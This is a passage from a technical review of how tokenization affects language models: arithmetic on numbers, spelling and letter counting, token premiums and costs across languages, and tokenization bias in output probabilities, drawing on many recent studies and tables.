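Chetverina's own scheme keeps the digits and labels each group with its size, so that 1234567 becomes "1m", "234k" and "567". Giving each combination its own token adds about 10,000 vocabulary entries. After the decimal point, the scheme pads every group to three digits with zeros. This makes 0.9 and 0.19 easier to compare, as 900 and 190 thousandths, but erases the difference between 0.1 and 0.100, which matters in prices and scientific measurements. An extra token could preserve that difference. Chetverina has not yet tested the scheme in a model.

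### Reasoning and calculators

Much of this matters less for a model that can write out its working. It can rewrite numbers with commas or as separate digits, then add them column by column. Singh and Strouse's rewriting experiment, an early example, removed most of the penalty without changing the tokenizer. A model that can run code only has to copy the numbers into a program correctly.

*IGC* (Dietz and Klakow, 2025) built a calculator into an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A small trained network extracts the numbers and the operation from the hidden states, a fixed procedure calculates the answer, and another trained network feeds the answer back into the model. The modified model solved 98% to 99% of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems with numbers of up to five digits.

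The tokenizer still affected the design. Dietz and Klakow first aligned the calculator's digits from the right, as people do on paper. This caused serious problems because Llama groups digits into tokens from the left. Aligning the calculator's digits from the left solved the problems.

Digit grouping is largely a solved problem for ordinary sums in current models that reason or use tools. It can still cause errors when a model answers immediately, which is how many small models run. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls number tokenization "a persistent bottleneck", but the studies it cites on this point date from 2023 and 2024. The experiments that isolate the effect of grouping also used older models, the most recent being GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B.

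### How models learn to spell

Since a token ID contains no letters, a model that receives "strawberry" as one token has to learn from other text that the word has three r's. Such text includes dictionaries, alphabetical lists, abbreviations and spelled-out words. Typos and capitals also help, because they make the tokenizer split a familiar word into smaller pieces.

Numbers provide a test of whether such knowledge ends up in the embeddings. GPT-2 has single tokens for 819 of the numbers below 1,000. *Convergent Evolution* trained a simple classifier to predict each number's remainder after division by 10, which is its last digit, from the embedding alone. The classifier was almost always right, so GPT-2 had evidently learned how these tokens end. It did no better than chance for remainders after division by 3 or 7, which the last digit doesn't reveal.

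Models have learned a lot about the letters in words too. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) tested Qwen3 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini on 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*. Each puzzle asks for words that use only seven given letters and include a required one. For example, "wagon" is valid when the letters are A, G, I, L, N, O and W, and W is required. Across 39 combinations of model and settings, no final answer contained a word with a letter outside the seven. The models' main weakness was missing valid words.

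### Counting letters

Language models can miscount the letters in a word even when each letter is a separate token. Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B how many times the most common letter appears in a word, using 1,001 words that each have five to ten letters and are single tokens in its vocabulary. Its accuracy was 66.5% with the usual single token and 73.5% with the word split into characters.

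This gain of 7 percentage points directly measures the harm from hidden letters in this task, but it removes only about a fifth of the errors. Some of the remaining errors may come from the model's unfamiliarity with single-character input, but many are probably failures to count visible letters.

Single characters also raised Llama's scores on two other tasks. Its score rose from 49.7% to 57.4% on writing a series of words whose initials spell a given acronym, and from 68.6% to 82.9% on choosing the right description of a piece of program code. The code task had the largest gain of the three tasks even though it doesn't ask about letters, so better access to spelling may not be the only explanation.

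Some small models seem to do hardly any counting. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families and found accuracy close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models usually answered "1" regardless of the word, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts.

### Word length or number of tokens

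Tuck and Verma's puzzles allow a comparison of tokenization with plain word length. On average, the models found 27.5% of the four-letter answers, 8.7% of those with seven letters and 3.0% of those with ten or more. Longer words usually have more tokens, so either could be responsible. Tuck and Verma calculated how strongly each one predicted success while holding the other constant:

| Models | Word length, tokens held constant | Tokens, word length held constant |
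|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 only | −0.399 | −0.004 |
| All three families | −0.446 | −0.110 |

A negative value means that the models found fewer words as length or token count increased. Among the Qwen3 models, which share a tokenizer, token count made no difference after controlling for length. Among words of equal length, the success rate was 1 to 5 percentage points higher for one-token words than for two-token words.

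This is good evidence against the idea that models miss long words because the tokenizer cuts them into more pieces. It is weaker evidence about whether tokenization hides letters from the model, because splitting a word into several tokens exposes more of its spelling, and the two effects could cancel out. The task also differs from counting, since the model has to think of words as well as check them. Long words tend to be rarer, and this analysis doesn't control for frequency. Tuck and Verma counted tokens with Qwen3's tokenizer for every model, so the second row is weak evidence of how Claude's or OpenAI's tokenizers affected their own models.

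The models often failed on some common words. People found "data" 91% of the time and the models missed it in 94% of attempts, while for "illicit" the figures were 84% and 98%. Many of the words that people usually found but the models usually missed have doubled or repeated letters. Tuck and Verma suggest that models favour typical letter sequences, though they did not test this. Reasoning raised Claude Haiku 4.5's best F1 score from 0.36 to 0.68.

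### Results from 2026

Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested eight open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Instead of counting one letter, the models had to say how long a string was, or whether it contained a given letter. The strings were English words or random letters, with the same distribution of lengths. These are the results after four solved examples:

| Model | Reasoning | Contains the letter? (English) | Length (English) | Length (random letters) |
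|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | on | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | off | 96.8% | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | on | 100.0% | 96.5% | 98.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | on | 99.5% | 94.5% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | on or off | 98.8% | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | on | 98.8% | 92.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | off | 98.5% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | off | 93.5% | 79.0% | 97.0% |
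| Qwen3.5 2B | off | 77.5% | 75.5% | 64.0% |

The larger models now count the letters in single words almost perfectly. Of the models that made mistakes, all but the smallest counted letters more accurately in random strings than in English words. Larni and colleagues attribute this to tokenization. A token covers about 3.2 characters of an English word but only 1.9 of a random string, so a model has fewer letters to infer from each token of a random string. Because the words and strings were matched for length, this is reasonable evidence that the tokenizer causes some of the errors. Gemma 4, for instance, received "undeclared" as "unde", "cl" and "ared" and counted eleven letters instead of ten.

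Their other argument is less convincing. Without reasoning or solved examples, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. If hidden letters were the main problem, one-token words should be the hardest, since they hide every letter. Words with more tokens are also longer, and this comparison does not control for length. Larni and colleagues add that random strings did better than English words with the same number of tokens, but such strings would usually be shorter.

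Reasoning helped Qwen3.6 recognize palindromes (words that read the same in both directions) when the model was given no examples. After four examples, however, it recognized them 88.6% of the time with reasoning and 95.2% without it.

The models almost always failed when they had to count characters over a long distance. Given a document of 200 to 500 words and two character positions, they had to copy the text between those positions. The best model, gpt-oss-20B, succeeded 6.75% of the time, and no other model exceeded 0.5%. gpt-oss-20B did no better on documents made of random strings, whose tokens are shorter, than on English ones.

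Larni and colleagues recommend using ordinary code for such tasks. They did not test the leading closed models, which are larger and can usually run such code themselves.

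## Unequal treatment of languages

The same text needs more tokens in some languages than in others. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, o200k_base, Odia, a language of eastern India, needs about five times as many tokens as English. People who use such languages pay more and wait longer for the same answer. It is harder to tell whether the tokenizer also makes the answers worse, because the languages it splits most finely often have little training text.

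### What a token premium costs

The token premium of a language L compares translations of the same sentences:

P(L) = Σ T(xᵢ in L) / Σ T(xᵢ in English), summed over the sentences i

T is the number of tokens. A premium of 2 means that the same content takes twice as many tokens as in English.

Arimbur and colleagues consider a customer support bot that handles 100,000 chats a month. In English, each chat has 800 tokens of input and 400 of output. GPT-4o costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so the English chats cost $600 a month. The same chats in Marathi take 1.82 times as many tokens, the median for the 25 Indian languages and scripts in their study, which raises the bill to about $1,090. In Marathi, a context window of 128,000 tokens, the limit on how much text the model can use at once, holds the equivalent of about 70,000 tokens of English. At 100 tokens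 per second, a reply takes 7.3 seconds in Marathi instead of 4 in English.

This calculation assumes that the bot replies in Marathi. Fixed instructions in English would cost the same for both languages, which would narrow the gap. The choice of model affects the cost far more than the premium does in this example, since the English chats cost 16 times as much on GPT-4o as on Sarvam 105B, an Indian model.

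In long conversations, the extra cost can exceed the token premium. Serval simulated an agent that resends the whole history each turn and adds text that takes 5,000 tokens in English. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but $4 once a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. With a French premium of 1.41, the French conversation reaches the higher price at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. From turn 29 through turn 40, each turn costs 2.8 times as much in French as in English.

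Training costs usually grow more slowly with the number of tokens than *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates. In that estimate, doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost, just as it quadruples the computation for attention. But attention is only part of the total computation, as Serval notes. Developers also usually train on sequences of a fixed length, so twice as many tokens means twice as many sequences, not longer ones.

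### Premiums from 2023 to 2026

Two studies from 2023 drew attention to the problem. According to Serval, Petrov and colleagues found premiums of up to 15, and Ahia and colleagues linked them to higher charges and less useful models. Newer tokenizers have reduced many of these premiums. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, compared ten tokenizers released between 2018 and 2024, including three generations from OpenAI:

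| Language | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 3.19 | 1.89 | 1.26 |
| Hindi | 7.51 | 4.83 | 1.59 |
| Bengali | 9.70 | 5.89 | 1.72 |
| Armenian | 10.04 | 10.02 | 1.80 |
| Telugu | 13.18 | 8.44 | 1.96 |
| Shan | 19.09 | 15.33 | 8.10 |

Shan, a language of Myanmar, still has a very high premium, and for some languages the premium has not fallen. For Santali, an Indian language with its own script, Arimbur and colleagues measured a premium of 12.8 with GPT-4's tokenizer and 13.7 with GPT-4o's.

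Premiums also vary widely between companies. Serval measured these on professionally translated news:

| Language | OpenAI o200k_base | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek V3 and V4 | Gemma 3 | Mistral Tekken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
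| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.73 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

Claude Opus 5.5's tokenizer had premiums of 1.45 for French and 1.15 for Chinese. These ratios understate how finely it splits text, since it uses far more tokens for English than the other tokenizers.

Open models' tokenizers often have higher premiums than OpenAI's. For *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) translated 120 short texts that help beginners fix Python programs. The Bengali versions had a premium of 1.56 with GPT-4o's tokenizer, 4.50 with Qwen2.5's and 4.44 with Mistral 7B's. A school that runs one of these open models offline to avoid fees would fit much less Bengali into the same number of tokens than with GPT-4o. The translators left error names such as "IndexError" in English, which lowered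 the premium. For texts mostly in Bengali script, GPT-4o's premium was between 1.8 and 2.1.

Indigenous languages of South America need more tokens than English by a smaller but consistent margin. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) found that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights took 1.6 to 2.7 times as many tokens in Guarani, Quechua and Aymara as in English with six widely used tokenizers.

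Other audits count tokens per word. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports averages across six tokenizers of 1.2 for English, 1.5 for French, 2.3 for Polish, 3.0 for Finnish, and 3.1 for Greek and Maltese. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) covers 19 African languages, all of which took more tokens per word than English with every tokenizer tested. With o200k_base, Hausa took 1.6 tokens per word, Amharic 9.0, and Bambara in the N'Ko script 10.9. Gemma 4's tokenizer used only 3.0 for Amharic.

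These counts compare tokenizers fairly within one language but can mislead across languages, because words carry more information in some languages than in others. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, mention a single Inuktitut word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". Somide divides tokens per word in each language by the English figure and gets 7.4 for Amharic with o200k_base. Churchill and Skiena compared token counts for whole sentences from the same collection and got 5.9, which is probably lower because Amharic uses fewer words than English to say the same thing. For Yoruba, Somide's ratio is only 1.85, while the studies that counted all the tokens found 2.4 on the programming texts and 3.1 on the Universal Declaration.

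Very low premiums can also be misleading, because some tokenizers replace long stretches of unfamiliar script with a single "unknown" token. This lowers the token count, but most of the text never reaches the model. Câmara describes this behavior in Tucano, a Brazilian tokenizer. It is a more likely explanation for the premium of 0.29 that Churchill and Skiena report for Chinese with T5's tokenizer. They presume that the tokenizer's vocabulary includes many Chinese characters, but their own breakdown lists only ten characters that take three bytes in UTF-8, as nearly all Chinese characters do.

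### Why premiums differ

The mix of languages in a tokenizer's training data strongly affects the premium. Serval trained tokenizers with 50,000 vocabulary entries each on the same amount of European Parliament text, varying only the share of French. The premium fell from about 1.82 with no French to 1.17 with 25% French. Raising the share to 75% reduced the number of French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased the number of English tokens by 3.8%.

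The mix of languages in a tokenizer's training data does not fully explain why some languages need more tokens than others. Arnett and colleagues trained about 7,000 single-language tokenizers for 97 languages. They compared tokenizers with the same method, vocabulary size and amount of training text (300 MB), and the number of tokens needed for the same translated sentences still varied widely between languages.

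One cause is that merges usually cannot cross spaces, so a text needs at least one token per word. A language that expresses the same content in many short words therefore cannot reach as low a token count as one that uses fewer, longer words. The share of spaces in the text explained 16% of the variation between languages. The overlap between the tokens in the training and test texts explained 24%, and the average length of the tokens in the test text explained 17%. These factors are related, and together they explained only 30%.

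Translations also differ in length. Serval's French news text had 1.18 times as many characters as the English original, which accounts for a large part of the French premium. The rest came from French tokens holding fewer characters each. Splitting all text into bytes would not make languages equal either. Arnett and colleagues cite a figure of 3.5 times as many bytes for Burmese as for English.

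A language's premium is higher when the vocabulary covers its script poorly, but languages written in Latin letters can also have high premiums. Mizo, an Indian language written in Latin letters, had a premium between 1.8 and 2.1 with every tokenizer that Arimbur and colleagues tested. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Yoruba, which is written in Latin letters with tone marks and dots, had a higher premium than Bengali in Roy and colleagues' programming texts.

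Users of many Indian languages could once avoid most of the extra tokens by typing in Latin letters. Arimbur and colleagues found that, with GPT-4's tokenizer, this cut the number of tokens by roughly half to three quarters in 12 South Asian languages. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, it makes little difference for most of them.

The amount of text available in a language may affect a tokenizer's vocabulary. Ukrainian and Polish have similar grammar and numbers of speakers, but Ovcharov found 2.7 tokens per word for Ukrainian and 2.3 for Polish. CulturaX, a large public collection of training text, has three times as much Polish text as Ukrainian. The two languages also use different alphabets, so the amount of text may not be the only reason for the difference.

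### Remedies for high premiums

Arnett and colleagues tried to reduce the differences in token counts between their single-language tokenizers. For seven of the languages with the highest counts, they trained tokenizers on parallel texts, which have nearly the same content in every language, but this changed the counts by only about 1% on average. Giving all languages the same larger vocabulary reduced the counts but left the spread between languages about as wide.

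Choosing a separate vocabulary size for each language worked much better. For each language, the researchers fitted a curve relating vocabulary size to the number of tokens, then used it to find the size at which the test text would take up about 56,000 tokens. The variance between languages fell to about 15% of its level with equal vocabularies.

They also tested SuperBPE, a variant of BPE that allows merges across spaces, so a phrase such as "New York" can be a single token. It lowered both the average token count and the variation between languages at every vocabulary size they tried. Their estimates suggest that combining it with separate vocabulary sizes would reduce the variation further. They did not train any language models, so these results concern only the number of tokens.

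In a multilingual tokenizer, entries for one language leave less room for the others. Sarvam, which builds models for Indian languages, addresses this with a vocabulary of 262,144 entries in its 30B and 105B models. These models have premiums of 1.2 to 2.5 across the Indian languages that Arimbur and colleagues tested. The earlier Sarvam-1 has 68,096 entries and a premium of only 1.14 for Hindi, but 7.4 for Urdu. Sarvam-1 also needs 17% more tokens for English than GPT-4o's tokenizer does, which makes its premiums look better than they are because they are measured relative to English.

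A vocabulary made for one language may also suit others with similar spelling. Tucano's tokenizer, built for Portuguese, had premiums for Guarani and Quechua about 24% lower than those of the best widely used tokenizer. Câmara, who founded a Brazilian AI company, suggests that spelling conventions inherited from Spanish and Portuguese may partly explain this. However, premiums are measured relative to English, for which Tucano needs more tokens than for Portuguese, so its lower premiums do not necessarily mean fewer tokens.

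Churchill and Skiena tried to reduce premiums in Llama 3.2 1B without retraining it. They added single tokens for characters that the tokenizer otherwise splits into several pieces, and estimated each new embedding from how the model processes those pieces. Across 12 languages, the shorter and original tokenizations of a sentence often produced similar hidden states in the last layer. This is encouraging, but it does not guarantee equally accurate answers.

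### Tokens per word and accuracy

Lundin and colleagues examined whether models are less accurate in languages with more tokens per word. They tested 11 models on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in five subjects, translated into 16 African languages. On average, the models scored 30 percentage points lower in these languages than in English.

For the ten models with known tokenizers, a straight line was fitted to accuracy against tokens per word, separately for each subject. All 50 lines sloped downwards. Of these slopes, 24 were statistically significant, and 12 remained so after correction for the number of tests. In those 12, each additional token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

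The link was weakest for the subject Global Facts, where the average drop was 3.6 points and no result remained significant after the correction. In English, the models also did worse on this subject than on the others, so their scores had less room to fall.

English or French may have strengthened the overall pattern. The published statistics imply 17 data points per line, one more than the number of African languages, so the extra point may be one of these two languages. Either would have few tokens per word, high accuracy and plentiful training text. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of scarce training data.

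Somide found no link at all. He compared tokens per word with GPT-4o's published scores in 15 African languages, averaged over general knowledge, logical inference and mathematics. Seven of the languages show the pattern:

| Language | Tokens per word | GPT-4o's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.64 | 69.1% |
| Lingala | 1.81 | 45.2% |
| Wolof | 1.85 | 37.0% |
| Swahili | 1.87 | 74.4% |
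| Akan/Twi | 1.91 | 41.6% |
| Zulu | 2.75 | 63.2% |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 59.3% |

Across all 15 languages, the correlation between tokens per word and accuracy was 0.04. Wolof and Swahili, for example, have almost the same number of tokens per word, but the model was twice as accurate in Swahili. Amharic has almost five times as many tokens per word as either, yet the model was far more accurate in Amharic than in Wolof.

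Somide attributes accuracy mainly to the amount of training text. This is plausible and agrees with the earlier finding that models recall frequent facts better in each of eight languages. But Somide did not measure how much text in each language GPT-4o was trained on, and OpenAI has not published those figures.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. With only 15 languages, a correlation of 0.04 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.5. Lundin and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4o and found five correlations between −0.29 and −0.50, depending on the subject. None of these remained statistically significant after their correction either.

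Somide also advises developers that they can choose a tokenizer based on cost without a predictable loss of quality. A comparison of languages within one model cannot support this advice, because a developer who switches to Gemma 4's tokenizer must also switch to the Gemma 4 model.

Comparing DeepSeek V3 and R1 provides another check, because they share a tokenizer but only R1 reasons at length before answering. In Lundin and colleagues' results, the accuracy gap between English and the African languages was 34 points for V3 and 23 for R1, mostly because accuracy in the African languages rose from 54% to 67%. Much of V3's gap therefore did not come from the tokenizer making text unreadable, although reasoning may also help a model recover from poor splits.

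Ovcharov instead kept the language the same and compared seven models on 347 questions about Ukrainian grammar and spelling. Models that used more tokens per word tended to score lower, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (ρ = −0.43, p = 0.34). Llama 4 Maverick used the fewest tokens per word (2.4) and scored highest (57%). Llama 3.3 70B used the next fewest (2.7) but scored only 33%.

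### Changing only the tokenizer

The best evidence comes from training the same model with different tokenizers. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) did this with 54 tokenizers and 31 languages. Each model had 1.27 billion parameters and trained on the same mixture of text. They measured, in bits per byte, how well the models predicted translated sentences in each language.

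In every language, the choice of tokenizer affected results more than the random starting point did. It mattered more for languages with less text in the model's training data (ρ = −0.52 between a language's share of the text and the spread of its results). No tokenizer was best for every language, and 16 of the 54 were best for at least one. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training data made predictions worse in all 31 languages.

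Scarce data and poor tokenization can therefore reinforce each other, which makes it hard to attribute a low score to only one of them. In the main comparison, every model trained on the same number of tokens, so a tokenizer that used more tokens for the same content left its model with less text to learn from. Models tended to predict a language better when their tokenizers encoded it in fewer tokens, but when Meister and colleagues adjusted for the amount of text, this link was significant under only one of their four methods. So part of the harm from a high premium may come from having less training text.

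The experiment measured prediction because several question-answering tests were too hard for models of this size. The models did show differences beyond chance on tests of grammar, logical inference and general knowledge, though the general knowledge test covered only four of the languages. The experiment did not test safety behavior, such as whether a model refuses a dangerous request in one language but answers it in another.

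Altıntaş and colleagues come closer to testing factual accuracy with their fourteen models. Typos and similar noise hurt these models more in the other four languages than in English, possibly because they had trained on less text in those languages. Using fewer tokens does not always help. For example, models missed Arabic place names most often when the name was a single token.

Giving more of the vocabulary to languages with little training text can make predictions in those languages worse. Meister and colleagues trained five tokenizers with equal amounts of text from 30 languages, instead of amounts that matched how much text each language had. With all five, predictions became worse on average for the 15 languages with the least text, which should have benefited most.

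In a more extreme test, the researchers gave the largest shares of the tokenizer's training data to the languages with the least text in the model's training data. Tamil received the largest share, and the model's predictions for it worsened by 0.267 bits per byte, the most of all 31 languages. The researchers suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn the embeddings of the added tokens. They had repeated the main models' training text two or three times. When they used a larger collection without repetition, predictions for Tamil worsened by about half as much.

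## Probabilities and confidence

Developers often use a model's token probabilities to measure its confidence in an answer. For instance, a company may send low-probability answers to a human reviewer. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

However, these probabilities are for tokens, and the company wants the probabilities of answers. A token's probability can differ from an answer's when a prompt ends partway through a token, when a text can be tokenized in several ways, or when an answer can begin with several tokens.

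### Prompts that end inside a token

*Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (Phan, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a source that produces only the letters A and B to explain the problem. After an A, the next letter is another A 70% of the time. The vocabulary contains "A", "B" and "AA", and the tokenizer always turns two A's in a row into "AA".

If the prompt is a single A, the next letter should be A with a probability of 70%. But the model receives the token "A", and in its training data another A never follows that token, because the tokenizer would have produced "AA" instead. A perfectly trained model therefore gives A a probability of zero and always continues with B. More training data doesn't help, since the model has learned the tokenized text correctly. A prompt of two A's doesn't have this problem. The next token is "AA" 49% of the time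 and "A" 21% of the time, which adds up to the correct 70%.

Phan and colleagues call this distortion tokenization bias. (Lesci and colleagues use the same name for a different effect, the higher probability of strings that have their own token.)

It also occurs in real models. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, gave OLMo 2 1B the prompt "Hello wor", which ends in the token " wor". The model assigned "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, because its tokenizer always encodes " world" as one token. After the shorter prompt "Hello", the model assigned " world" a probability of 0.03, about 60 times as high.

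English prompts rarely cause this problem unless they end in a space or in the middle of a word. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so a complete word usually ends where a token ends. Chat systems avoid the problem because special tokens separate the user's message from the reply.

In other kinds of text, a token often continues past the end of a word. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, measured this with seven tokenizers. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, 14% to 25% of word boundaries fell inside a token. In German, which joins words into compounds, the share was 3% to 38%. In program code, more than half of the punctuation marks ended inside a longer token with every tokenizer except Gemma's.

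### Token healing and byte-level probabilities

A simple remedy is token healing, which *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) credits to Lundberg and Ribeiro. It removes the last token from the prompt and requires the next token the model generates to begin with the removed text. If the prompt is "Hello wor", token healing removes " wor", and the model can then generate " world".

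Going back one token, as token healing does, is not always enough. Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, use the prompt "yummy", which their example tokenizer splits into "yum" and "my". Token healing can find continuations that start with "my", but it misses the sequence "yum", "m", "yum", which also begins with the letters of the prompt.

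Their own method considers every possibility. A covering sequence is a canonical token sequence that begins with the text of the prompt and whose last token reaches or passes the prompt's end. The probability that a text begins with the string x is the sum over these sequences:

P(x) = Σ P(t), summed over all covering sequences t of x

The probability that the next byte is a is then:

P(a | x) = P(xa) / P(x)

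In the example with A and B, suppose half of all texts begin with A. The first token is then "AA" in 35% of texts and "A" in 15%. Both tokens cover the prompt "A", so P(A) = 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5. Only "AA" covers the string AA, so P(AA) = 0.35. The probability of a second A is therefore 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7, the correct value. The conversion needs no extra training, because the correct probability was already implicit in the model.

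Hayase and colleagues' ByteSampler does the same calculation with less compute. On average, it processes 0.72 more tokens per text than ordinary generation, compared with 2.09 for an optimized version of the method by Phan and colleagues.

Xu and colleagues tested the remedies by asking Qwen3 32B to repeat a text and giving it the start of the repetition. The table shows how often the model continued correctly.

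| Start of the repetition | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends inside a token | 15.4% | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Cut back to the previous token boundary | 93.9% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| Ends inside a token, with token healing | 99.1% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
| Ends inside a token, with ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Larger models did no better than smaller ones and often did worse, perhaps because they had learned more thoroughly how their tokenizers usually split text. Some of the failures were harmless, such as a different wording with the same meaning, but a missing character in code can stop a program from running.

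For ordinary questions, the correction makes little difference. Phan and colleagues found that Mistral 7B scored 63.6% on TriviaQA when predicting tokens and 63.5% when predicting bytes. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored 62.1% both ways. But on a code completion test that cut programs at random points, byte-level prediction raised CodeLlama 7B's success rate from 45.0% to 63.9%, and token healing raised it to 62.7%. Tokenization bias is therefore a serious problem for autocompletion but probably a minor cause of factual errors.

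### Adding up all tokenizations

Tokenization also affects the probability of a complete text. A model could write " cat" in any of the eight ways listed earlier, and each has its own probability. The true probability of a string S is the sum over all its tokenizations:

P(S) = Σ P(T), summed over every tokenization T of S

A string's probability is the sum of P(T) over every tokenization T of that string, where P(T) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in T, each given the tokens before it. Standard practice uses only the canonical tokenization. The full sum usually has too many terms to compute, and *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing it is #P-hard, which makes an efficient exact method very unlikely.

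Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated the sum from K = 30 random tokenizations of each text. They drew these from a distribution Q that favours tokenizations the model finds probable, then corrected for that preference:

P(S) ≈ (1/K) Σ P(Tₖ) / Q(Tₖ)

The table shows how much the log-likelihood, the logarithm of a text's probability, improved when they included the other tokenizations.

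| Text | Model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| French | BLOOM 1.7B | 0.10% |
| English news | GPT-2 | 0.30% |
| English Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 0.45% |
| Urdu | BLOOM 1.7B | 1.00% |
| Basque | BLOOM 1.7B | 1.31% |
| Twitter posts | GPT-2 | 1.56% |
| Transcribed speeches | GPT-2 | 1.99% |

The difference was at most about 0.5% in most cases. For Wikipedia, it was 0.005 bits per character, so the true probability of a ten-letter word would be about 3.5% higher than its canonical probability, which would raise a probability of 0.60 to 0.62. The same calculation gives an increase of about 15% for the speeches.

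These averages hide large differences between words. When Chirkova and colleagues sampled from Q on Wikipedia, 90% of words had more than a 99.9% chance of receiving their canonical tokenization. For 0.7% of words, including "temnospondyls" and "semiaquatic", the chance was below 50%. Standard scores are therefore least accurate for long, complex words, many of which are rare.

It is debatable whether the extra terms reflect the model's beliefs. Phan and colleagues object to scoring models on non-canonical sequences because these never appear in training. An ideal model would give them no probability, and the canonical score would be exact. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that real models give every such sequence a little, so the canonical probabilities of all texts can add up to less than 1. The shortfall is usually small. *Where is the signal in tokenization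 space?* also found nearly all the probability on the canonical tokenization, and *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) found much of the remainder on sequences that differ from it only slightly.

### One answer, several first tokens

Splitting can have a larger effect when an answer has several accepted names. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, give an example in which the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave its possible first tokens these probabilities:

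| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Saint" | 0.244 |
| "C" | 0.131 |
| "St" | 0.115 |
| All first tokens of the correct answer | 0.501 |
| "Mos" | 0.312 |

The total is slightly more than the sum of the three listed tokens' probabilities, so other spellings presumably account for the rest. The correct answer had about half the probability in total, but the model output "Mos", probably the start of "Moscow", because that was the most probable single token.

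The tokenizer is only partly responsible, since "Saint" and "St" are different spellings under any tokenizer. But both begin with "S", so if the model chose one byte at a time, "S" would have a probability of at least 0.244 + 0.115 = 0.359, compared with 0.312 for the "M" of "Mos". Unless other tokens beginning with "M" made up the difference, the model would start with "S" and probably go on to write "Saint".

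The total of 0.501 may also overstate the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, because "C" and "St" can begin many other names and the sum includes the probability of those names too.

Yeom and colleagues tested models from the Qwen and Llama families on 3,000 short questions each. They looked for errors in which the first tokens of the correct answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2 but the model started with a different token. In the instruction-tuned Llama models, these errors made up 3.3% of wrong answers at 1 billion parameters and 10.2% at 70 billion. The next table describes them.

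| Llama model | Share of the correct answer's probability on its top token | Probability of the wrong token | Wrong token's probability divided by the correct answer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, base | 66% | 0.26 | about 1.0 to 1.1 |
| 70B, base | 81% | 0.33 | about 1.0 to 1.1 |
| 1B, instruction-tuned | 76% | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| 70B, instruction-tuned | 99% | 0.49 | 1.45 |

In the large instruction-tuned model, nearly all of the correct answer's probability was on one token, so splitting across tokens could not explain the errors. The wrong token was more probable. Even in the smaller models, the wrong token was on average about as probable as all the correct first tokens together, so adding these up would not fix a typical error. The cathedral example is an unusually clear case of splitting, because the wrong token had a probability of 0.312 and the correct first tokens had a total of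 0.501, a ratio of 0.62.

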